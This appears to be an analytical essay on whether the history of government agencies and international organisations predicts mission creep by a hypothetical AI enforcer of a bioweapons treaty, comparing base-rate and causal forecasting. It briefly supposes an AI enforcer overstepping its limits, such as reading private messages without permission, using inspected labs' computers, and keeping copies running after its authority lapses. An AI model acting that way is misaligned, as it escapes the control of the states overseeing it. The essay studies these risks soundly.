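# Does the history of institutions predict how an AI enforcer would behave? Inference from outcomes and inference from causes

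## The prediction at issue and two ways of making it

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or a group of them, with the task of enforcing a specified set of rules and the power to do it. Nobody has built one to police a treaty between states, but several writers on the long-term risks of AI have proposed it, often for a narrow job such as upholding a weapons ban. A common objection is that many human institutions began with one job and ended up with several. An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers it has formally been given. Mission creep is growth in what the institution does beyond its original mandate, whether or not anyone later authorises the growth. People who raise the objection predict that an AI enforcer would undergo mission creep too.

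We can make this kind of prediction in two ways. We can count how often mandates grew in the past and assume the next one is as likely to grow. Or we can ask what made them grow and whether those causes would be present in an AI system. Both methods start from the same history but can lead to different predictions.

### A treaty with an AI enforcer

Suppose that a hundred states sign a treaty against building engineered pathogens as weapons. Another class of weapon would serve about as well as an example. The treaty gives an AI system a single task, to prevent anyone from building such a weapon. It allows the system to read the order books of companies that sell synthetic DNA, observe laboratories through their own instruments, and shut down equipment that someone is using to make a banned pathogen. The system has a fixed yearly allowance of money and computing power, and its authority lapses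 after twenty years unless the states renew it. A principal is the person or body that delegates a task and has the job of overseeing it. Here the principals are the states, acting through a council.

The closest real diplomacy has come to the hypothetical enforcer is a passage in President Trump's speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The passage lasted less than two minutes, and *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), a post on an arms-control blog, describes it as having little substance. Ten weeks after the speech, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reported that no further action had followed and that no expert on the convention expected AI alone to close its verification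 gap. A verification system would also do less than the hypothetical enforcer, because it would report violations but leave governments to decide what to do about them.

The convention's troubles do explain the idea's appeal. The convention has no useful enforcement mechanism, and talks on verification have largely stalled since the United States refused to support a proposal in 2001. Fluegel describes the technical obstacle as one of dual use, since the same equipment and processes can make medicines or weapons and an observer cannot quickly tell which. An inspector would have to look very closely at a great deal of legitimate work, and laboratories have secrets to protect. A reader suggested a solution in the comments on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay that proposes an AI peacekeeper. A human inspector cannot unlearn what he has seen, but an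 AI inspector's operators could wipe its memory after each visit and release only the official report on the one banned weapon. With that protection, the inspector could search far more widely than any police force is allowed to.

Distrust between rivals is another reason. States that want the same ban may each fear that the others will cheat or manipulate human inspectors for their own ends. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long argument that AI could make institutions last, suggests that such states could jointly design an AI system around their compromise and arm it to enforce the terms. *A night-watchman ASI* describes a similar peacekeeper, an artificial superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) that would be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

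Many people who want to ban a technology would not use machines to enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states enforce the treaty themselves through sanctions, asset restrictions and, where other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations. *Treaty-Following AI* instead proposes AI agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent restrains its own conduct and has no authority over anyone else's, so it is not an AI enforcer.

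Growth of the mandate would matter because the means to do this one job would serve for many others. A system that can watch every laboratory needs only modest changes to watch other workplaces. Another reader of *A night-watchman ASI* made this point against the forgetful inspector: even if the searches really do begin as a hunt for bioweapons, the precedent then exists, and people will be tempted to use it for something else. (The same reader allowed that a transparent enough AI might lessen the problem.)

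Growth might also be hard to undo. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a research paper on lasting effects of AI, describes how decision-makers might make an AI-enforced constitution permanent. They would train a system with the goal of enforcing the constitution, give it the power to do so, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have that goal. Death has limited this kind of permanence in human institutions, since each generation of officials is replaced by another with somewhat different values. It would not limit an AI enforcer in this way. The checks would tend to protect the original mandate against drift, which is an advantage, but if the principals amended the constitution to include new tasks, the same checks could preserve those too.

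More immediately, the prediction can affect whether the enforcer is ever created, because a state that expects the mandate to grow has a reason to stay out of the treaty even if it wants the ban.

### What can grow, and who makes it grow

"The mandate will grow" is too vague to test, and research on international organisations has already had to break the idea into parts. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, divide an organisation's power into its tasks, the range of issues it deals with, and its capabilities, meaning the staff and money it needs to carry out those tasks. A statistical analysis in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, separates the number of policy areas an organisation covers from the specific powers it holds, such as setting agendas, monitoring or settling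 disputes. The spread of authority among several bodies inside an organisation was associated more with the accumulation of powers than with the number of policy areas. Growth in tasks and growth in powers can thus have different effects, and a forecast that doesn't separate them will be hard to check.

An AI enforcer's mandate, as defined above, covers its tasks and powers but not its budget or lifespan. An enforcer that still polices only engineered pathogens in its thirtieth year, with ten times its original computing allowance, has kept its mandate even though its budget and lifespan have grown. That growth may still worry its principals, because spare capacity and long tenure could make it easier for its tasks to expand later.

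Each of the four can grow because the principals decide that it should, or because the enforcer takes more than they have given it. In the weapons-ban case the possibilities look like this:

| What grows | Growth that the principals authorise | Growth that the enforcer takes for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The council adds chemical weapons to the ban | The system starts to police chemical plants on its own initiative |
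| Powers | The council lets it read private messages | It reads private messages without permission |
| Budget | The council doubles its computing allowance | It runs its own work on the computers of laboratories it inspects |
| Lifespan | The council renews it after twenty years | It keeps copies of itself running after its authority lapses |

Familiar cases of institutional growth often fall in the middle column. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than a decade later and assigned some of its functions to the agency, according to a note to *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty. In 1992 the United States sent troops to Somalia with the declared aim of protecting aid deliveries, and within months they were pursuing the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid. *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on limited wars that widened,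 notes that they did so under a broadened UN mandate. Both cases count as mission creep in the sense used here, which is wider than the everyday sense because it doesn't imply that anybody disobeyed.

The difference between the columns matters for AI. *A night-watchman ASI* assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, meaning they can reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. If that assumption holds, most of the right-hand column no longer applies. The middle column still applies in full, because a perfectly obedient enforcer will take on whatever new work its principals give it. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the social effects of AI, goes further and argues that algorithmic systems normally operate through function creep, the drift of a data system into uses beyond its first one. It attributes this to political entanglement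 and to how easily people can alter software, neither of which requires any ambition on the machine's part.

Some growth does not fit this division neatly. The night-watchman essay proposes that the AI continually improve itself to stay ahead of other systems, and suggests letting it earn resources in the world economy. The principals would have authorised the process in advance without choosing any particular increase. Interpretation raises a similar difficulty. The author suggests that where the rules are unclear, a panel of people might decide, or the system might simulate such a panel and follow the result. In the second case, the enforcer itself would be working out where its mandate ends. Amendments would require a consensus of the major powers. This would slow authorised growth, but it would also protect growth that had already happened, because a single power that liked the new arrangement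 could block its repeal.

A mandate can also be wide from the start. One reader complained that the night-watchman essay includes duties well beyond peacekeeping, such as preventing premature claims to territory in space and stopping "underhanded" negotiation. If the founding treaty contained those duties, performing them would not be mission creep, but their inclusion would be a reason to doubt that the mandate was ever narrow.

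### The two inferences

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have proved much more changeable than a simple view of delegation would suggest, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research it has funded. On that view, principal and agent settle the terms, and the agent's tasks, scope and capabilities then stay fixed until further notice, so there should be nothing to predict. Because institutions can change, nobody can tell from a treaty's text alone what its enforcer will be doing in twenty years, and people turn to experience.

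Outcome extrapolation predicts a new case from how often a result occurred in past cases, without using the causes of that result. Applied to the enforcer, it runs:

1. The mandates of past institutions have usually grown.
2. An AI enforcer would be an institution with a mandate.
3. So the mandate of an AI enforcer would probably grow.

Mechanism-based inference predicts a new case by asking which causes of the past result are present in it:

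1. The mandates of past institutions grew because of causes C1, C2, ..., Cn.
2. An AI enforcer would have some of these causes and would lack others.
3. So its risk of growth would differ from theirs in a stated way.

The words "in a stated way" mean that one must say how AI is different, not only that it is. Suppose, for illustration, that agencies' budgets grew because officials' careers depended on running larger departments, and that agencies gained tasks because governments gave new work to whichever body already had the equipment. An AI enforcer with no career to advance would lack the first cause. The second would remain, because it depends on governments rather than on the enforcer. Other things being equal, the enforcer would then be less likely than a human agency to press for a larger budget and about as likely to receive new tasks.

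The two inferences can lead to different predictions from the same facts. Suppose a commuter's 8:10 train was late on eight of the last ten Mondays, five times because weekend track repairs had overrun and three times because a slow goods train was ahead of it. The repairs finished for good last week. Someone who goes by the record alone would put the chance of a delay next Monday at eight in ten. Someone who goes by causes would leave out the delays due to repairs and put the chance at about three in ten, provided that the goods train runs as often as before and that the repairs were not masking delays the goods train would have caused anyway.

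Reasoning from causes can give a more worrying prediction than reasoning from outcomes. If the railway had finished the repairs and then added two more goods trains to the line every Monday, reasoning from causes might give a figure above eight in ten. Likewise, if software is as easy to put to new uses as the AI Now Institute essay maintains, one cause of growth could be stronger in an AI enforcer than in a human agency.

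The commuter who trusts the record does not need to know why trains run late, and his figure includes the effects of causes that nobody has noticed. But he has to assume that next Monday belongs in the same class as the last ten. In the argument about AI, the second premise of the extrapolation makes this kind of assumption, because it treats having a mandate as enough to class the enforcer with armies and development banks. The premise looks almost trivially true because the treaty does give the enforcer a mandate, but someone else might class the enforcer with automatic devices that apply a rule, such as speed cameras, whose record may be quite different. The first premise is also open to dispute, though historians can at least check it by counting cases.

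The commuter who reasons from causes relies heavily on "track repairs" being the true explanation, but the station staff may have said it only because they had no other. The premise that institutions' mandates grew because of C1 to Cn is open to the same doubt. The second premise is weaker still, because it concerns the inner workings of a system that does not yet exist. To say that a cause is absent from that system, one must also know what would count as that cause in a machine. For instance, one must know whether an AI system that has learned to finish its assigned task almost regardless of the consequences has something that functions like an official's wish for a larger department.

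## Do mandates always grow? The historical record

Outcome extrapolation starts from the premise that the mandates of past institutions have usually grown. People often go further and say that public bodies, once created, never go away. Political scientists have tested this second claim by listing public bodies and checking which still exist. Their counts are also relevant to growth, because a mandate stops growing once nobody holds it, and most familiar examples of growth come from bodies that lasted long enough to become well known.

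### Counting dead agencies

For decades, scholars of American government largely assumed that federal agencies last. The usual explanation was that an agency builds up allies in the legislature and among the people it serves, so each year of survival makes the next more likely. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) was one of the first studies to test that assumption. It compared the federal organisations that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, a period that included the Depression and a world war. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15% of the 1923 organisations had disappeared by 1973.

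A later count, in Lewis's (2002) *The Politics of Agency Termination*, had a very different result. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the government's directory, to list the administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, educational and research institutions, and bodies shared with other countries. Of the 426 agencies on his list, 251 had closed before the end of 1997.

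Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of his article. Lewis does not explain the difference. His statistical models use only 423 of the agencies, but that also gives 59%. The 62% is probably a slip, and 59% is safer to use. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) later corrected the data and removed two courts and every agency meant to be temporary. They counted 227 closures among 398 agencies, or 57%.

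Boin and colleagues made a similar count of the 63 federal organisations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term as president, between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. Of the organisations that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, so most did not end because Roosevelt's opponents had come to power.

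Other governments may well close their agencies less often than the United States does. Glor (2013) reviewed mortality studies on public, private and non-profit organisations and found the highest average death rate in the American federal government, ahead of private business.

### How 15% and 59% can both be right

Kaufman took the organisations that existed on a certain date and traced what became of them. Lewis did the same for organisations that the government founded after a certain date. The two methods give different answers even when agencies cease to exist at the same rates.

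Kaufman's list of organisations alive in 1923 left out any that had already closed, so durable ones were overrepresented. Organisations that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 were also missing, because they existed on neither of his dates. Lewis's list has neither gap for the years it covers, since it includes short-lived agencies too.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new government founds ten agencies at the start of every year. Six of each ten close after exactly five years, and the other four last a century. Someone who follows one year's ten agencies, as Lewis did on a larger scale, will see 60% of them close.

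Now suppose someone takes an inventory at the end of the fiftieth year. There are 200 long-lived agencies, four from each year, but only 30 short-lived ones, six from each of the last five years. Over the next fifty years, all 30 of the short-lived agencies close and none of the 200 do. By then, 13% of the 230 agencies in the inventory have closed, which is close to Kaufman's figure. Over the same fifty years, the government has founded another 500 agencies, and 270 of those have opened and closed without appearing in an inventory at either date.

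The example also helps explain a discrepancy in accounts of Kaufman's work. Lewis reports 27 terminations among 421 agencies, which is about 6%, not 15%. The two figures are consistent if the 421 includes agencies that appeared only on the 1973 list. Since 27 is 15% of 180, about 180 agencies would have existed in 1923, and the other 240 or so would have been created later. None of these newer agencies could count as a death, because the 1973 list included only agencies that were still alive. Counting the same way in the invented government gives 30 deaths among 460 agencies, or between 6% and 7%.

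Boin and colleagues note that Kaufman readily admitted a heavy bias towards continuity. Other differences between his study and Lewis's widen the gap. Kaufman looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, and Lewis cites research suggesting that these are more secure than independent commissions. Kaufman also used a narrower definition of death, which required the boundary around a group of people to have disappeared. Lewis also counted a death when an agency changed its name, location and functions together, even if its staff and some of its work carried on.

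Lewis's method is the better guide to what will happen to a body that does not exist yet. A new AI enforcer would have to survive its first years like any other new organisation, and most of Kaufman's organisations had done that before he began counting.

### Risk at different ages

If agencies became safer with every year, their risk of closure would be highest at the start and then fall. Another line of theory predicts that the risk starts low, because the founding coalition designs the agency to be hard to attack, and rises as that coalition breaks up.

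Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being closed first rises and then falls. In their model, a politician does not know at first whether a new agency is competent or loyal, and learns mainly from rare events such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician waits until there is enough bad news to justify it, which keeps the early risk low. An agency that goes for years without such an event comes to look safe, and its risk declines. Some agencies never produce enough bad news and survive indefinitely.

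To test this, Carpenter and Lewis estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes at a given age if it has lasted until then. The rate started low, peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly, with another bump at 28 years that may reflect how few agencies in the data were that old. Median survival time was 12 years. The curve is evidence against both of the older theories, but it is weaker evidence for the learning model, since other processes could produce the same shape. They allowed for changes in the party in power, but had no data to test whether agencies close when their running costs reach a certain level.

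Politics also made a large difference. Lewis estimated that an agency founded when one party held both the presidency and Congress was about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party then held both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision. A treaty is more like a statute than an executive order in this respect, because many governments must agree to undo it.

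### Organisations of states

An AI enforcer for a weapons ban would answer to many governments, so international organisations are an obvious comparison. A somewhat smaller share of them have ceased to exist than of American agencies, though over a much longer period. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) cites a widely used dataset in which 200 of the 534 organisations that states have created since 1815 no longer exist, or 37%. In another dataset, 218 of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015, or 39%. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average.

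An organisation can survive without making progress towards its mandate. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) measured how active international economic organisations had been from 1950 onwards. She classed about 52% as alive and functioning, about 10% as essentially dead and nearly 38% as zombies, which continue to operate but make no progress towards their mandates. Her share of dead organisations is much lower than 37%, but she covers a single field and a shorter period, so the figures do not conflict.

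Well over a third of the organisations in Gray's sample were zombies, which had kept their mandates but achieved little under them, so survival is weak evidence of expansion. Some zombies may even have gained tasks on paper. A state worried about surveillance by an AI enforcer would care whether the enforcer could carry out a new task, which a count of formal tasks does not measure.

### Survival is not growth

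A body can last a century with the same tasks it began with, lose tasks and continue, or gain many and still close. To say that mandates *usually* grow, one would need to know how many bodies had mandates and how many of those mandates grew. The studies above give the first number for certain groups of bodies, but they don't show how many mandates grew, shrank or stayed the same.

Finding out whether mandates always grow would require a list of each body's tasks and powers for every year it existed, including bodies that have closed. It would also require a rule for deciding when one task has become two. This is possible in principle, as The Loop's analysis of international organisations counted policy areas and powers separately. The survival studies report what percentage of agencies survived or closed, but without such a record for the same agencies, we cannot work out what percentage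 grew.

The impression that mandates always grow may come partly from the growth of government as a whole. Lewis found that agencies closed in almost every year after 1946, but the total number kept rising because the government founded new ones faster than it closed old ones. A government can therefore do more without expanding any single agency's mandate. States have also often created a new international organisation when they might have reformed an old one. An AI enforcer would be a single body, so growth in the total number of organisations does not show that its mandate would grow, and its principals could meet a new need by setting up another body beside it.

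Some rules for counting deaths would even treat growth as a death. The United States set up the National Archives in 1934. In 1949 the organisation moved into the General Services Administration, became the National Archives and Records Service, and received new responsibilities for federal records. This was clearly growth, and the principal authorised it. But Lewis's data show a new agency in 1949, because the name and functions changed. His rules imply that the old agency died, although it was founded too early to be on his list. Boin and colleagues count a single organisation that still exists, because the same man continued to lead it in the same building with the same staff.

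### A mandate that stayed narrow, and one that ended

The European Commission of the Danube began work in 1856, under the treaty that ended the Crimean War, to regulate navigation and carry out technical works on the lower Danube. It had powers close to those of a sovereign state, with its own ships, police and courts, but it kept to the business of the river and did not become a general government for the region. It lasted until 1939, when the rise of Russian power in eastern Europe undermined Western control of the waterway.

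This is a useful precedent for an AI enforcer because it combined a narrow task with very strong powers and survived for more than eighty years. It shows that such a combination is possible, but a single case cannot show that it is likely, and a river is easier to draw a boundary around than the whole of biotechnology.

Congress established the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways and abolished it in 1995. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had closed ten years earlier. Carpenter and Lewis say that budget cuts had arguably made both agencies ineffective before they formally closed, and that such cuts often come before termination. If so, an agency can start shrinking well before its recorded closing date, and a study that records only when agencies open and close will miss this.

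### The bodies that people remember

Several agencies Roosevelt created are still well known in the United States, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Few people remember the Textile Labor Relations Board or the Electric Home and Farm Authority, which both closed in 1937. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted, because the ones that disappeared are harder to see. Lewis suggests that this bias may explain why agencies founded before 1946 seem more durable than later ones, and it could also distort beliefs about how mandates grow.

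Suppose 40 out of 100 bodies expand their mandates. If expansion helps a body survive, perhaps 30 of those 40 will still exist decades later, but only 15 of the other 60. An observer who looks only at the 45 survivors will find that two-thirds of them expanded, when the true share was 40%. But if expansion makes enemies and so reduces a body's chance of survival, the observer will underestimate the share. If 10 of the bodies that expanded survive and 35 of the others do, only 22% of the survivors will have expanded.

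*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* (Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues) describes two schools of thought. One holds that public bodies must adapt to changing demands or lose the support they depend on. The other holds that bodies are more likely to survive if they stay the same, because attempts to change their core purpose usually fail and make them look unreliable. Adaptation is broader than growth, since an agency can also adapt by giving up a task. The evidence from independent American agencies does not favour the first school. Agencies that adapted proactively ran a higher risk of termination, although staying the same gave no clear protection.

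The Office of Technology Assessment shows how an institution's growth can lead to its abolition. Congress set it up in 1972 to advise on the technical and scientific effects of laws and government actions. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans came to resent what they saw as unwarranted expansion into fields outside its original charter, such as health care. Their resentment had no serious consequences while Democrats controlled Congress. After Republicans won a majority, they abolished the office in 1995, officially to save money. The office could fairly be counted as an example of mission creep, but its mandate did not keep growing.

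Differences in survival may also make mandate growth look more common than it was. International organisations with several broad functions have tended to outlive those with one narrow purpose, so many of today's wide mandates may belong to bodies that were broad from the beginning, while narrower ones have disappeared. This pattern is also mildly discouraging for the weapons-ban enforcer, whose single task would put it in the group that tends to end sooner.

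### Where the tasks go

A body's functions can continue after it closes. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the commission's remaining functions. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up the authority to do something once it has legislated to do it, and that "terminated" agencies usually hand their functions on. A critic of AI enforcers could therefore accept every number in this section and still object that the enforcer's powers might outlast it, because the states could abolish it and pass its access to every laboratory to something else.

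Dijkstra and colleagues provide the best support for this objection. They looked for what they call an afterlife in 26 major international organisations that had ended. Earlier datasets had mostly recorded whether another organisation formally took over, and their classifications differed for a fifth of the cases. One listed the League of Nations as replaced and another as dead. Dijkstra and colleagues looked instead for continuity in legal and institutional arrangements and in assets, a term that covers more than buildings and money. They found some afterlife for 21 of the 26 organisations. Other institutions fully replaced nine and took over parts of another twelve, while the remaining five disappeared entirely.

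Even so, 17 of the 26 endings involved some loss of functions or assets, which counts against the view that mandates always grow. In the twelve partial cases, other institutions took over only some of the functions or assets, and in the five dismantled cases they took over none. Dijkstra and colleagues also studied only major organisations, partly because closing them was likely to leave gaps that states would have to fill. Minor bodies may disappear without a successor more often.

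An institution can still grow by inheriting the work of one that closes. In the mid-1990s, Republicans in Congress wanted to close both the National Biological Service and the United States Geological Survey. They ended the first as an independent agency and transferred most of its staff and functions to the second, which gave the Survey a larger mandate. Internationally, the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees took on operational tasks like those of its predecessor, the International Refugee Organization, soon after that body closed. If states already had an AI enforcer that monitored laboratories and had spare money, it would be a natural place to send the work of another body they had decided to close.

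Public bodies often close, many within a couple of decades. The record best supports the claim that when important ones close, their tasks commonly pass at least in part to someone else. A state that joins the weapons-ban treaty should therefore not assume that abolishing the enforcer would abolish its powers. Mandates do not always grow, since some stay narrow and many end. It may be true that they usually grow, but establishing this would require counting the mandates that grew, not just the bodies that survived.

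## Choosing which past cases count

Anyone counting how many mandates grew would first have to decide whose to include, because an AI enforcer has something in common with both police forces and speed cameras.

### One enforcer, six classes

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Every case belongs to many sets, which creates what philosophers call the reference class problem.

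Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 out of 100 treaty bodies expanded their mandates and 10 out of 100 automatic devices did. An AI enforcer would be both a treaty body and an automatic device, so its chance of expanding would be 70% based on the first class and 10% based on the second. Both figures may be accurate, but neither shows which one to use. Knowing both does not help, because they do not show how often cases in both classes expanded. If five of the past cases belonged to both, all five or none of them could have expanded without changing either percentage.

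People usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for the view that probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects rival accounts of probability, at least those that give real guidance about what to expect. Part of his answer is that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. Growth is 70% likely given that something is a treaty body and 10% likely given that it is an automatic device, and the two statements don't conflict. But he concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which one to rely on. A state deciding whether to join the weapons-ban treaty is in that position.

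The enforcer in that treaty fits into at least six classes:

| Class | Feature the enforcer shares with it | What one would expect from its well-known members |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory agencies | Applies rules to private companies under delegated authority | New tasks by statute, but also frequent closure |
| Treaty inspectorates | Checks compliance on behalf of many governments | New powers within the same subject |
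| Constitutional courts | Applies a text that is hard to amend | Growth through interpretation |
| Central banks | Does a technical job at a distance from daily politics | Gains after a crisis, and sometimes losses |
| Police forces | Watches people and can use coercion | New uses for existing powers |
| Automated control systems | Is a machine that applies a rule | No growth on the machine's initiative, though its owners may find new uses for it |

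The right-hand column comes from familiar examples and contains no base rates. In 2009 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave its staff the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its fact-finders had previously established only whether an attack had happened. The US Supreme Court first struck down an act of Congress in 1803, although the Constitution does not expressly grant it that power. The Bank of England lost supervision of commercial banks in 1998 and regained it in 2013, after the financial crisis. The FBI began in 1908 as a small group of investigators and later took on counter-intelligence. London installed cameras to charge drivers for entering the city centre, and in 2007 the government gave counter-terrorism police live access to the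 data.

All six shared features are real, so pointing to one does not rule out the others. The enforcer could shut down a laboratory itself, which makes it more like a police force than a treaty inspectorate, though inspectorates may look like the obvious choice. An opponent of the treaty could cite the history of police forces, and a supporter could cite the history of automated control systems.

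### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and its obstacles, while someone who takes the outside view ignores those details and looks at how similar cases turned out. LessWrong's *Inside outside view*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives an example. A person who expects to complete a fifth of a project each day will predict that it takes five days. If the same person has always finished just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside-view forecast is 30 days.

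*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells an episode in which Kahneman experienced the difference directly. He was designing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools with a small team, and asked everyone how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who knew the field well how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought the present team had fewer resources and less potential than most, and the project ended up taking eight years.

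*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so their forecasts are too optimistic.

The outside view in this original sense is outcome extrapolation. Mechanism-based inference is closer to the inside view because it looks at the particular case, but the evidence against the inside view does not automatically apply to it. Kahneman's team were judging their own plan and had reasons to hope it would go well. A critic who lists the causes of mandate growth and finds most of them in an AI enforcer has no such plan to protect. The enforcer's designers do, so the warning applies more strongly to them. Researchers who study large projects use the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' tendency to dismiss earlier cases because "our project is different". Designers who dismiss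 the history of institutions because their enforcer is an AI could easily be showing the same bias.

### Forecasting the cost of projects

Large construction projects provide the most evidence for the outside view. In reference class forecasting, a planner collects finished projects of the same type and works out how far each one exceeded its estimate. If half of them went over by more than 30%, a planner who accepts an even chance of an overrun adds 30% to the new estimate, and a more cautious planner adds more.

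Britain was the first European country to require reference class forecasting for government-sponsored transport projects, according to a review of 61 papers (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *Reference class forecasting*). The American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, but in addition to traditional methods (Flyvbjerg, *From Nobel Prize to project management*).

Most of the direct comparisons in the review favour the method. It improved on the ordinary cost estimates in a study of 420 completed building projects in Turkey. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that it outperformed two standard techniques, one that simulates a plan many times with random variations and one that projects from the work and spending so far. However, Cantarelli and colleagues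 say that comparison used data from only one construction project. A researcher studying transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt the method, possibly because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

In another Turkish study, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early in a project, but two statistical models did better after the design stage. This is probably because planners by then knew enough about the individual building to make use of its details. An AI enforcer that exists only as a proposal is at the earliest possible stage, which would favour the outside view if there were a suitable reference class.

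The method has also been useful even though scholars disagree about causes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who developed it for infrastructure, attributes overruns mainly to optimism and to deliberate underestimates by people who want their project approved. Other researchers attribute them to complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error. A planner can add 30% to an estimate without deciding who is right. This is an advantage of outcome extrapolation, since anyone who replaces it with a causal account of institutions takes on a dispute that the planner can avoid. But as with the commuter's train, the old record becomes a poor guide if the causes change.

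### Forecasting the outcome of conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested a similar idea on disputes between people, which resemble treaty politics more than roads do. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a quarrel between neighbouring states over water, a hostile takeover and a nurses' pay claim, and disguised those whose outcome experts might recognise. The experts had a list of three to six possible endings for each conflict.

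Some experts simply chose an ending from the list. Others followed a procedure called structured analogies. They described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity out of ten, and noted which ending it matched. The researchers used the ending of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert predicted something else.

Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts averaged 32% accuracy over 106 forecasts, while experts using structured analogies averaged 46% over 97. Accuracy reached 60% in the 23 forecasts from experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the analogies would have been right 45%.

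Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The structured task took more effort, so the experts who completed it may have differed from the others. An expert who can recall two relevant conflicts from experience may also know more about the subject in general. The experiment covered only eight conflicts, and the results varied widely between them. Analogies raised accuracy from 50% to 92% in the water dispute but lowered it from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. Still, the comparison favoured analogies in seven of the eight conflicts.

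Green and Armstrong suspect that people who use analogies without a set procedure tend to find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

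Role-playing may predict conflicts better than structured analogies do. Green had earlier asked people to role-play conflicts and recorded how they ended. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release from the operations research society INFORMS, reports that this reduced forecast error by 47%. Structured analogies reduced it by 21% relative to unaided judgement, although the two figures come from separate studies. People in a role-play take on the parties' aims and react to each other's moves, which is closer to reproducing the causes of an outcome than to counting past outcomes. The research on conflicts therefore does not favour outcome extrapolation over every alternative.

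### What the successful forecasts had in common

The project forecasts used one measure throughout. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) insist on measuring every overrun against a consistent baseline, and they choose the budget at the time of the decision to build. Their critics preferred the budget at the time of the contract, which comes later and usually makes the overrun look smaller. A count of growing mandates would also need to use the same starting point for every body. If a treaty body gained ten tasks in its first amendment and none afterwards, its mandate has grown a great deal since its foundation but not since the amendment.

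Flyvbjerg and colleagues also want researchers to include every project with valid data and to consider how the sample might be biased. They admit that their original 258 transport projects were probably not representative. Managers with bad records have a reason to withhold their figures, so the true overruns were probably larger than the sample showed. With mandates, survivorship bias could cause the opposite error.

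The past projects also resembled each other and the new project. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2017) used a class of only 25 projects, but all were roadworks in one city. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average overruns of 40% for rail, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. A planner who put a railway in the wrong class could more than double the correction.

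The conflict experiment met these conditions less well. Its analogies came from the experts' memories and could be quite different from each other, but they still improved the forecasts. Loose comparisons can therefore help, though 46% accuracy with a short list of possible answers is far from dependable. Experts on the weapons-ban treaty could also supply analogies, but they would have no direct experience of a body run by an AI.

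### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, have argued about how far this evidence extends to AI. They disagreed about how fast AI would transform the world, but the same arguments apply to the growth of mandates.

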